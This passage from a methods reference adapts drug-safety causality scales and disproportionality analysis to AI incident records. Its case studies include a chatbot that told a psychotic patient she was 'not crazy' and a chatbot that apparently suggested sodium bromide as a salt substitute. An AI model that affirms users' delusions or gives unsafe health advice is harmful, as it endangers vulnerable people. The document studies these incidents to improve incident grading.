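Timing is often easier to establish for a chatbot than for a drug because messages are timestamped, but the start of the harm may be much less clear. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. To grade timing, a coder would need the dates of her first symptom and of the first message that could have fed a delusion, which matter more than the date she first opened the app.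 Nobody has established a typical delay between chatbot use and psychosis, so gaps of two days and three months are both hard to interpret.

Logs serve the same purpose in AI incidents as blood tests do in suspected drug reactions. A complete log shows what the system wrote, what the user had asked for, and which of them introduced an idea. Screenshots are weaker evidence because whoever took them chose what to include. Even a complete log proves only exposure, just as a blood test can show that a drug is present but not that it caused a rash. If a chatbot tells a user that they are being followed, the log does not prove that the user believed it because of the reply.

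Amount of use is a poor substitute for dose, partly because data are missing. One entry in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a synthesis of published cases, describes repeated and prolonged use with "exposure intensity not systematically quantified". Better measurement would not remove the main problem, which is that illness can increase use. If a man's chatbot use rises from one hour a day to nine in the week he becomes manic, the usage record looks the same whether the chatbot kept him awake and made him ill or he was awake and talkative because he was already ill.

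Improvement after a person stops using a chatbot is convincing evidence that the chatbot caused the harm only if little else changes at the same time. A person who deletes the app and gradually loses the delusional belief, without medication, offers a fairly clean dechallenge (a test of whether symptoms fade when the suspected cause is removed). A hospital patient usually loses access to the chatbot on the same day that doctors start medication, withhold other drugs and help the patient sleep. The effects of resuming use are just as hard to interpret, and the product may have changed in the meantime. It would also be unethical to ask someone to resume use and risk another psychotic episode.

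An investigator can give the same input to the same version of an AI system and see whether it produces the same output, without putting anyone at risk. Drugs do not allow an equivalent test. The test works well for a triage tool, where the dispute is about the output. For a chatbot, it answers only part of the causal question, because it reproduces the reply but not the person's reaction to it.

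Other causes matter most, and reports often leave them out. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes a man's episode to a substance, although the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Without the substance history, a coder reading the same messages might well have blamed the chatbot for the whole episode. Aquilina's patient had a low fever and had not slept for a week, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

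The mechanism for chatbot psychosis is still tentative. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable user's habits combine with a chatbot's tendency to agree and to invent facts. A laboratory test in which a chatbot endorses an actor's delusion makes this mechanism more credible, but it does not show whether a particular patient received such a reply.

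### One-off decisions, deepfake fraud and deliberate misuse

Several of these criteria fail when the harm comes from a single act. Suppose the father in the earlier voice-cloning scam had used another bank and nobody had stopped the £8,000 transfer. The money would have left after the call, so the timing would fit, but it would fit equally well if the voice had played no part in his decision. There would be no amount of use to measure, and ending the call would not bring the money back.

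| Criterion | Long chatbot use | One-off decision | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Useful, if the coder can date the first symptom | Almost always fits | Almost always fits |
| Logs | Show both sides of the conversation | Show the input and the output | A recording of the fake, if one exists |
| Amount of use | Weak, because illness can increase use | Not applicable | Not applicable |
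| Stopping and resuming | Weak, because treatment often starts at the same time | Not applicable, but an investigator may be able to replay the decision | Not applicable |
| Other causes | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
| Known mechanism | Provisional | Often possible to check | Usually obvious |

The AIID's but-for question, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, is more useful for such cases. For the father, the question is whether he would have paid a caller with a stranger's voice. If he had hung up on two ordinary scam calls that month and says he paid because he recognised his daughter, the voice clone very probably contributed. If he had already agreed to pay after a text message and the call only confirmed the account number, the answer is much less clear.

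For the triage death, the coder needs to know whether staff would have seen the patient sooner without the low rating, and whether earlier treatment would probably have prevented the death. The coder might be able to settle the first question from a waiting-room record, but the second requires a medical opinion. The tool's contribution to the death is no more certain than the weaker of the two answers.

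In deliberate misuse, someone chose to cause the harm, and the drug scales don't account for such a person. That person's intent doesn't remove the software's contribution. Atherton and McGregor count a deepfake scam as misuse even if the tool that made the fake worked as designed. The fraudster may be entirely to blame, and the voice clone can still receive a high causality grade.

The but-for question has its own weak points. It can give the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough. If a hiring tool and a biased manager each independently reject an applicant, the rejection would have happened without the tool, and also without the manager, so the question clears both. A coder should record such a case as two sufficient causes. The question also invites a yes or no, while the evidence is usually a matter of degree. The WHO-UMC words can express that degree:

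| Grade | Evidence that the harm depended on the AI system |
|---|---|
| Certain | Records show each step from the system to the harm, and nothing else can explain it |
| Probable | The account is well supported, and other explanations are unlikely |
| Possible | The account is plausible, but another explanation could also be right |
| Unlikely | The timing does not fit, or another explanation is clearly better |
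| Conditional | Someone is likely to obtain missing evidence, such as a log or a medical report |
| Unassessable | The evidence is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can improve it |

This table and the record it belongs to were made for this reference. The table supports the provisional grades given earlier to the filed legal citation and the Instagram takeovers. "Probable" is fair for the citation because the lawyer admitted using a chatbot, and the opposing side would not have spent six hours looking for the case if it had not been invented. A log showing that the chatbot produced the citation would raise the grade to "certain". The grade for the Instagram accounts is "probable" because the hackers may have taken some of them another way.

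### A psychosis case scored item by item

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, describe a patient they call Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. She had depression and anxiety, and took the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had no history of psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover.

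She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

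Afterwards her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and returned to hospital for three days.

The table applies Naranjo's questions to the first episode, with ChatGPT as the suspected "drug". The middle column gives the most defensible score. The others give scores that a stricter or more generous rater could argue for.

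| Question | Strict | Main | Generous | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pierre and colleagues knew of no comparable case in the psychiatric literature |
| 2. Event came after use | 0 | +2 | +2 | She had no earlier psychosis, but the idea about her brother may have preceded the chats |
| 3. Improved on stopping | 0 | 0 | +1 | She also received antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant |
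| 4. Returned on resuming | 0 | 0 | +2 | It returned, but several other things had changed |
| 5. Other causes | −1 | −1 | 0 | Sleep loss and a stimulant; a generous rater could treat them as risk factors only |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| 7. Toxic level | 0 | 0 | +1 | No toxic level exists; a generous rater could accept the log instead |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | Use and sleeplessness rose together |
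| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot before |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | +1 | Hospital staff observed the psychosis |
| **Total** | **0** | **2** | **7** | Doubtful, possible or probable |

The main score of 2 means "possible". The WHO-UMC scale gives the same grade, because the timing is reasonable but other drugs or an illness could also explain the episode. Her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder. The difference between a score of 0 and a score of 7 comes mostly from the questions about stopping, resuming and other causes, and a published grade should include the coder's answers to them.

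The relapse is hard to treat as a positive rechallenge because other things had changed too. She was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep. ChatGPT had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so she was not using quite the same product as before. Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which they take as support for the view that its role may have been coincidental.

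LiverTox's instructions for cases with several suspected drugs are to score each one separately, treat the highest scorer as the cause, and consider whether the drugs interacted. Methylphenidate would score 3, one point more than ChatGPT, only because psychotic symptoms are already among its known risks. It would be a mistake to blame the stimulant on that basis, because the extra point reflects how long doctors have studied each product, and a new technology will usually score lower for that reason. An interaction between sleep loss, the stimulant and the chatbot fits the facts at least as well as the stimulant alone.

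Pierre and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming Ms. A's delusions. This is compatible with a grade of "possible", because it concerns the content of her beliefs. Without a chatbot, she probably would not have believed that she could reach her brother through one. But the logs can't show whether she would have become psychotic that week anyway, with some other delusion. A case can therefore pass the but-for test too easily if a coder defines the harm narrowly, as the specific delusion. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio and television, and those delusions too would have been different without the technology. The harm to grade here is Ms. A's psychotic episode and hospital stay.

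### A poisoning case without a chat log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) presents almost the opposite evidence. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department, afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. After improving somewhat, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

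The medical evidence that bromide caused his psychosis is strong. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide has been known for a century to cause psychosis in some cases, his doctors had ruled out several other causes, and he recovered over three weeks of treatment. Bromide scores about 8 on Naranjo's questions, at the upper end of "probable".

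The evidence for ChatGPT's role is much weaker. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the conversation and could not be sure which version the patient had used. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought the answer had probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That test, a demonstration in this report's terms, makes the patient's account more believable, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him or whether he had asked about food.

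A coder should grade the two links separately, using "probable" for the link from bromide to psychosis and "possible" for the link from ChatGPT to the bromide. The grade for whether ChatGPT caused the psychosis cannot be higher than the grade for the weaker link, so the coder should record "possible". "Conditional" would be wrong unless someone has a realistic chance of recovering the conversation.

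Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. Those terms may matter to a court assigning responsibility, but they should not affect the causality grade because they don't change whether the answer led the man to buy bromide.

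### What news reports leave out

Most coders will work from a news story, not a clinical report. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in JMIR Mental Health, examined such stories. The researchers searched Google News for English and French articles that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 cases. Two people coded each article. The researchers did not try to verify the events, and most of their figures count articles rather than cases, so a widely covered case weighs more.

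The articles' causal wording was more careful than the researchers had expected. Of the 61 articles coded for causal wording, 33 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and 5 used "caused". But "alleged" is not a grade of causality, because reporters use it for any claim that a court has not settled, whether the evidence is strong or weak. Many of these articles involved lawsuits.

Articles with stronger causal wording did not have stronger evidence. Of the five articles that used "caused", two relied on family testimony, two on other or unknown sources, and one on chat logs or screenshots. Five is a small sample, but the only article with police or medical documents made no explicit causal claim. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles.

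Missing clinical detail is the larger problem for grading. Psychiatric history was unreported or unknown in 38 of the 71 articles, and only 12 explicitly reported a history. Four mentioned any alternative explanation. About half of the 61 coded articles did not specify how long or how intensively the person had used the chatbot. If a story quoted "You're not crazy" but left out the stimulant and the sleepless nights, Ms. A's case would look quite different.

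A coder who has only such a story should usually choose "possible", because the story gives a plausible explanation but no way to rule out others. "Conditional" is better when a lawsuit is likely to bring out the full logs and medical records, and a coder who chooses it should return to the case later. If the story consists of one relative's suspicion and nobody can trace the person or the conversation, the case is "unassessable".

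The OECD's monitor has no field for such doubts. In late December 2025, many outlets repeated a Wall Street Journal report in which psychiatrists described a possible link between chatbots and psychosis. The monitor's software collected this coverage in one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, and labelled it an incident. The automatic explanation includes the words "The harm is realized and significant".

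The labels on individual articles show that this judgement was unstable. Two Spanish-language sites ran the same headline, that psychiatrists were warning of a possible link, and the software labelled both articles incidents. It labelled a third site's article, with almost the same headline, a hazard because no harm had yet been confirmed. In the explanation for a Montenegrin article, the chatbots' use is "associated with" serious harm in one sentence and the harm is "directly linked" to the chatbots in the next, with nothing to justify the stronger wording.

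The software correctly identified that people had suffered harm, since the coverage mentioned patients in hospital, suicides and a killing. But it wrongly treated that harm as proof that the AI system had caused it. It also combined general warnings with many people's cases, which need separate records because they could deserve different grades.

### From one case to a population

As with drugs, grading one case does not measure how common the harm is. Even if a case of chatbot psychosis were graded "certain", the harm could still affect anywhere from one user in a thousand to one in ten million.

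Grading many cases "possible" can hide a real effect. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 people develop psychosis in a year, and heavy chatbot use raises the number to 24. If all 24 patients had also slept badly, taken drugs or had a family history of psychosis, an honest assessor would grade every case "possible" and could not pick out the 4 extra cases. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use chatbots heavily would reveal the increase.

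Drug-safety staff use different methods to assess a single report and a series of reports. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, the WHO-UMC scale is for single reports. For a series, the centre uses criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, which include whether different studies agree and whether more exposure brings more harm.

Research on chatbot psychosis has begun to move beyond single cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the health records of a large US medical centre to estimate how common the condition was and what part chatbots had played. Unlike case reports, health records cover a known group of patients, so researchers can use them to estimate a rate. But patients at a medical centre are not a sample of chatbot users, so that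 rate can't be read as the risk to a typical user.

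## Why reports do not mirror harms

An AI incident database contains only the harms that someone noticed, connected with an AI system and made public. Many harms are left out, and those included are not a random sample. A count of incidents can therefore mislead readers about how much harm there is and which products do the most.

### The inclusion funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to reach a public database. Suppose AI scribes add a false claim of drug use to 1,000 patients' records in a year, as one did to Rebecca Green's record. The percentages in the table are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter.

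| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The patient or a doctor notices the false claim | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | Someone realises that the software wrote it, not the doctor | 50% | 300 |
| Recording | Someone keeps evidence of the error instead of just correcting the file | 60% | 180 |
| Disclosure and reporting | The evidence reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist | 40% | 72 |
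| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 36 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 75% | 27 |

No filter removes more than 60% of the cases that reach it, yet only 27 of the original 1,000 remain.

The filters remove far fewer cases when harms are easier to see. If robotaxis have 1,000 minor collisions in the same year and 90% pass each filter, about 531 will reach the database. A reader comparing the two totals would conclude that robotaxis cause about 20 times as many harms as scribes, although the real numbers are equal.

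A change in one filter can also look like a trend. If patients learn from news coverage to suspect the software, attribution might rise from 50% to 75%. The database would then receive about 40 scribe cases instead of 27, even though the scribes made the same number of errors. That increase matches the 50% yearly rise in reported incidents that TIME cited.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and clearly linked to AI, with an English-speaking victim who has the resources to complain. Their example is an American chatbot that produces a shocking reply, which goes viral and draws a statement from the company. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually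 replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

The capture filter depends on few people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, although some use keyword alerts or search for cases. If a few of the busiest contributors lost interest, the AIID could record fewer new incidents for that reason alone.

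### How much drug safety misses

Researchers can measure under-reporting when they have a more complete count to compare with the voluntary reports, such as one from monitoring every patient on a hospital ward. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies of this kind. The median estimate was that 94% of drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

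Severe reactions can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

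Reporting rates vary too widely for a standard multiplier to correct a count. A hundred reports would represent about 2,500 cases at the Canadian rate and about 140 at the Australian rate.

Some harms go unreported because the people who could report them don't recognise them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a drug reaction. Of those 55, 43 said they had never recognised a suspected one. Some may have worked in jobs where reactions are rare, but others had probably seen reactions and missed them. Reminding either group of their duty to report would achieve little.

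AI harms are often even harder to notice than drug side effects. A patient with a rash knows about the rash and can tell the doctor which tablets they take. A rejected job applicant may not know that software sorted the applications, and would need to see how it treated other people to suspect that it was unfair.

AI has no overall under-reporting rate to compare with the 94%, because calculating one requires a nearly complete count of harms. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, describe the true number of AI failures inside companies as unknown, since firms that care about their reputation have reason not to disclose them. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because US companies have to report crashes and researchers can compare those reports with news coverage.

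### What companies disclose to investors

Two studies of US securities filings suggest that companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must regularly tell investors about their finances and risks. Both studies searched these filings for disclosures of incidents listed in public databases, but they counted different things.

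Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for mentions of particular incidents in company reports. Of the 1,597 incidents in the AIID on 27 July 2026, 1,389 dated from 2019 or later, and they could match 307 of these to a listed US company. Most of the others involved organisations they could not identify with confidence (400), individuals or unnamed actors (398) or private companies (243). For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

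| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and just one of them in the rest. The few specific disclosures tended to involve large costs or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million from Cruise, its driverless-car business.

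To check the search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and found nothing the search had missed. They had too few disclosed cases to tell whether companies were more likely to mention severe incidents.

All 307 incidents were already public, so the absence of 98.7% of them from company filings does not show that companies hid them. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one dangerous chatbot answer may matter a great deal to the person who receives it but hardly at all to Alphabet's shareholders. Companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or on earnings calls, which the study did not cover. Still, anyone who tried to build an incident database from these filings would miss almost everything already in the AIID.

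Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the *type* of risk involved in an incident, either before it happened or in their next filing. They examined 1,901 incidents from the three databases they had merged, and in half of them (950) the company had made no such disclosure. A company that warns investors that its chatbot might give false information counts as having disclosed that risk, even if it never mentions an actual false answer. This looser standard is why their disclosure rate is 50% and the other study's is 1.3%.

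Allmendinger and colleagues found that the company had reported the incident itself in 33 of 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. That is close to the other study's figure, but both studies use the AIID, so the two figures are not independent. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, similarly found that AI developers and users reported too little.

Filings covered the risk type in 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of those involving broad harm to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm appears in filings mainly when someone can make the company pay for it. Neither study covered private companies, though one of them, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

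### Slow harms and missing voices

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, includes 316 cases in which the main harm to the child was sexualisation and 79 in which it was addiction or compulsive use. The researchers caution against concluding that sexualisation is four times as common. A fake nude image of a pupil has a victim, a date and perhaps a police investigation, while a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event for anyone to report.

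The collection relies mainly on English-language sources, and the researchers did not record where the incidents happened, so they cannot say which regions are missing. It also contains no accounts from children themselves. Each account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform that had reasons to choose that case. For 112 of the incidents, the reports had too little detail for the researchers to classify the harm to the child.

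Some errors inflate the count. One product can generate many incidents, and the source databases may list related events separately. These duplicates don't fill gaps in reporting, because they add to the cases that already attract attention.

### Reporting that changes with a product's age

In drug safety, the number of reports can depend on how long a drug has been on sale. Reports on a new drug rise to a peak around the end of its second year and then decline, a pattern known as the Weber effect. The usual explanation is that doctors watch closely for reactions to a new drug and lose interest once those reactions are familiar.

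The evidence for this pattern is mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it in European reports on one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, while reports on another kept rising. In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) examined 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. The trade publication Reactions Weekly (2014) reported their result under the title *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS*, referring to the FDA's reporting system. The study came from AdverseEvents, a healthcare informatics company, which announced in a press release (2014) that it had debunked a supposed limitation of the FDA's data. A company that analyses such data may have an interest in that conclusion, but 62 drugs are a much broader test than three.

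A fall in reports after a product's launch can also reflect a real improvement. For the arthritis drug iguratimod, researchers followed every patient who took the drug instead of waiting for reports, a method called "all-case surveillance". *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* found that reactions were most frequent straight after the launch and declined after the manufacturer introduced precautions.

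A lawyer citing a court case that a chatbot invented makes the news the first time it happens, but probably not the five-hundredth. Trout and colleagues expect growing public attention to AI to bring more reports into the AIID, but they also expect individual failures to attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. They suspect that the second effect is much stronger, though this is a judgement and not a measurement.

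The age of an AI product is also hard to define, because the model behind a familiar name may be only a few weeks old. If reports on a chatbot fall in its third year, journalists may have lost interest or a new model may have fixed the problem. To tell which, an analyst could look for a source that doesn't depend on novelty. If news stories about invented citations fall by half while court orders that mention them double, the problem has probably not gone away.

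### Publicity, lawsuits and new duties

"Stimulated reporting" is the idea that a warning, news story or advertisement prompts people to send reports they would not otherwise have sent. One possible stimulus is the television advertising that US law firms use to find patients whom a drug may have injured. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) compared the amount of this advertising over a year with 412,901 reports to the FDA on 28 groups of drugs, and did not find that the advertising increased reporting.

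Other kinds of publicity may have more effect. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of drugs for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, suggests that published warnings may explain a peak in reports on two of the drugs in 2013. It attributes a later rise, between 2017 and 2018, mostly to a change in the law that required companies to start forwarding reports of non-serious reactions. Most of the additional reports were non-serious or came from consumers. Reports then fell between 2021 and 2022, perhaps because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

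All three changes could happen with AI. A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide might lead other parents to read their children's chatbot conversations. New reporting duties in the EU and the United States will probably raise the number of known incidents, whether or not harms increase. Journalists concentrating on chatbots may write fewer stories about software that decides who receives welfare benefits.

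Stimulated reports aren't necessarily false. A mother who finds a disturbing conversation after reading about a lawsuit may have discovered a real harm that nobody would otherwise have noticed. A coder can often avoid mistaking a burst of such discoveries for a burst of new harm by recording the dates of both the harm and the report. If a database receives 30 reports in the month after a lawsuit and 24 of them concern events from earlier years, most of the increase is a backlog.

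### Company figures that rise with better detection

AI companies also publish their own figures, such as how many accounts they have banned or how many suspected child-abuse cases they have reported to the authorities. Trout and colleagues point out that these figures rise when a company invests more in detection. Suppose 10,000 people abuse a chatbot and the company catches and bans 20% of them. The next year only 8,000 people abuse it, but better software catches 50%. The number of banned accounts doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, although the number of abusers has fallen by a fifth.

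Such figures also count cases where the company prevented harm, because it may ban an account before the user hurts anyone. Some contain duplicates, because when several users complain about the same content, each complaint can count separately.

Different measures of AI problems grow at very different rates. In data collected by Trout and colleagues, OpenAI's content-moderation figures grew about fivefold from 2024 to 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the number of public incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled and the number of lawsuits involving generative AI roughly tripled. Trout and colleagues combined these sources into one index but acknowledge that it mixes actual harms with attempts, prevented harms and allegations. A company that reports very few violations may have a safe product or may not be checking for violations.

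### Why demonstrations have a different bias

Harms go unrecorded when nobody notices or reports them. Researchers always know about their own tests, so the bias in reports of vulnerabilities comes from which tests they choose to run and publish.

Selective publication is well documented in medicine, but there it usually hides harm. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review of 28 studies that compared published articles on clinical trials with unpublished documents on the same trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones.

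People who test AI systems for weaknesses have the opposite incentive, because a system's failure gives them a result to publish. Suppose 50 teams try to make chatbots give dangerous medical advice. Ten succeed, and nine of those publish, but only four of the 40 unsuccessful teams do. Readers will find 13 papers, nine of which (69%) report a successful attack, although only 20% of the attempts worked.

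Researchers also tend to test famous products. The campaigners who posed as 13-year-olds tested ChatGPT, and the Stanford speech-recognition study covered five of the largest technology companies. Testing these products is sensible because so many people use them, and a finding about ChatGPT is more likely to make the news. But a small company's medical scribe could have the same weakness for years without anyone publishing a test of it. Similarly, a team that works in English will usually write its test questions in English, even if the product fails more often in Swahili.

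Differences in how openly developers report problems also skew the record. For example, most of METR's public cases of agent misbehaviour came from Anthropic's own reports, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others.

This problem is smaller for benchmarks if researchers run a fixed set of questions on a fixed list of models and publish every score. Readers then see which models passed as well as which failed. The list may still leave out obscure products.

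Extra demonstrations can't make up for harms missing from the total, because the two mostly involve different systems. The invented figures below compare a famous chatbot with an obscure program that assesses benefit claims.

| | Famous chatbot | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 200 | 200 |
| Harms reported | 20 | 2 |
| Demonstrations published | 60 | 0 |
| Combined count | 80 | 2 |

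Under-reporting alone makes the chatbot look 10 times as harmful as the benefits software. Adding the demonstrations makes it look 40 times as harmful, although the number of people harmed is still the same.

Counting demonstrated vulnerabilities alongside realized harms also makes an incident count unreliable as a lower bound, which is one of its few safe uses. Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm, because so many cases are missing that even a database with some duplicates probably understates the total. That reasoning works only if the records are of harms. If a product has injured 10 people and a database holds three of those cases plus 20 laboratory tests, its total of 23 exceeds the true number of injuries. A coder who wants a minimum should first remove every record whose outcome is "none" or "near miss".

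### Which remedies help

CSET recommends requiring companies and other organisations involved with AI systems to report certain incidents promptly to an independent body, such as a government agency. This would mainly increase disclosure of incidents that a company knows about and would prefer to keep quiet. It would not help with errors that nobody has noticed. If the reports are confidential, the agency also needs to publish totals, or the public databases will be no more complete than before.

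To find unnoticed errors, someone has to follow a defined group and check everyone in it. A hospital could take 2,000 appointments where doctors used an AI scribe, compare each recording with the scribe's note, and count the false statements, including those no patient noticed. The hospital would need permission to use the recordings, and the checks would take a lot of staff time, so checking a random sample is more realistic than checking every appointment.

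The same exercise can measure under-reporting. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, calculated reactions per 10,000 daily doses from voluntary reports and again from a study that actively looked for reactions. Suppose the hospital finds 10 false drug claims in its 2,000 notes, or 5 per 1,000. If patients have complained about only 4 in the other 80,000 notes, or 0.05 per 1,000, about one error in a hundred leads to a complaint. That ratio would apply only to this hospital and this kind of error. At a clinic whose patients can read their notes online, a much higher share of errors might lead to complaints.

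Following a product's users won't reveal harm to people who never used it, such as victims of fake nude images. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and platform data for harms that are very common or very private. Researchers can ask a random sample of teenagers, including those who never told an adult, whether anyone has made such an image of them, though some will not know or will not want to answer.

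Registries can reduce the bias in demonstrations. Many medical researchers register a clinical trial before it starts, so that others can see if the results never appear. People who test AI systems could register the product, version, language and planned number of attempts. If the 50 teams in the earlier example had done so, readers would know that 37 results were missing. Security researchers may not want to reveal a target in advance, but a registry could seal the entry until the vendor has had time to fix the weakness. A registry would still miss casual experiments posted on social media.

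Any of these remedies will change the counts when it begins, as the new reporting duty did in Germany. A database should therefore record when each duty, survey or detection system started, and which channel each case came through. If 300 of a year's 500 incidents came through a channel that did not exist the year before, an analyst can set those aside and compare the other 200 with the previous year's total.

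## Detecting signals in a collection of reports

An analyst who can't trust the number of reports on a product can still look at what those reports are about. If leaks of private messages make up 12% of the reports on one chatbot and 3% of the reports on all other AI systems, the difference needs explaining, even if nobody knows how many leaks went unreported. Drug-safety analysts call such a difference disproportionality. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori et al., 2025) dates the idea to the 1970s and its routine use to the late 1990s.

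Comparing the share of each product's reports that involve leaks has an advantage over comparing counts, because some reporting biases cancel out. Suppose journalists cover a famous chatbot five times as readily as its rivals. Its reports of leaks and of every other harm both rise fivefold, so the share of leaks stays the same. If leaks are easier to notice than other harms, their share rises for every product, and the comparison between products changes little.

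The bias doesn't cancel when publicity links one product to one harm. In VigiBase, the WHO's global database of drug reports, Fusaroli and colleagues found one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine up to 1998. In 1999 alone there were 42, against an expected 0.4. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed a link between the vaccine and autism. News coverage linking one chatbot to teenage suicide could distort a comparison in the same way.

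### The two-by-two table

The figures in this example are invented. A database holds 2,000 incidents, and 100 of them concern System X, a chatbot. Harm Y is the exposure of a user's private messages.

| | Harm Y | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 12 (a) | 88 (b) | 100 |
| All other systems | 60 (c) | 1,840 (d) | 1,900 |
| Total | 72 | 1,928 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of the reports on X by its share of the reports on all other systems:

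PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.12 / 0.0316 = 3.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 12 to 88 for X and 60 to 1,840 for the others:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = 22,080 / 5,280 = 4.2

The two ratios are close whenever the harm is a small part of the reports.

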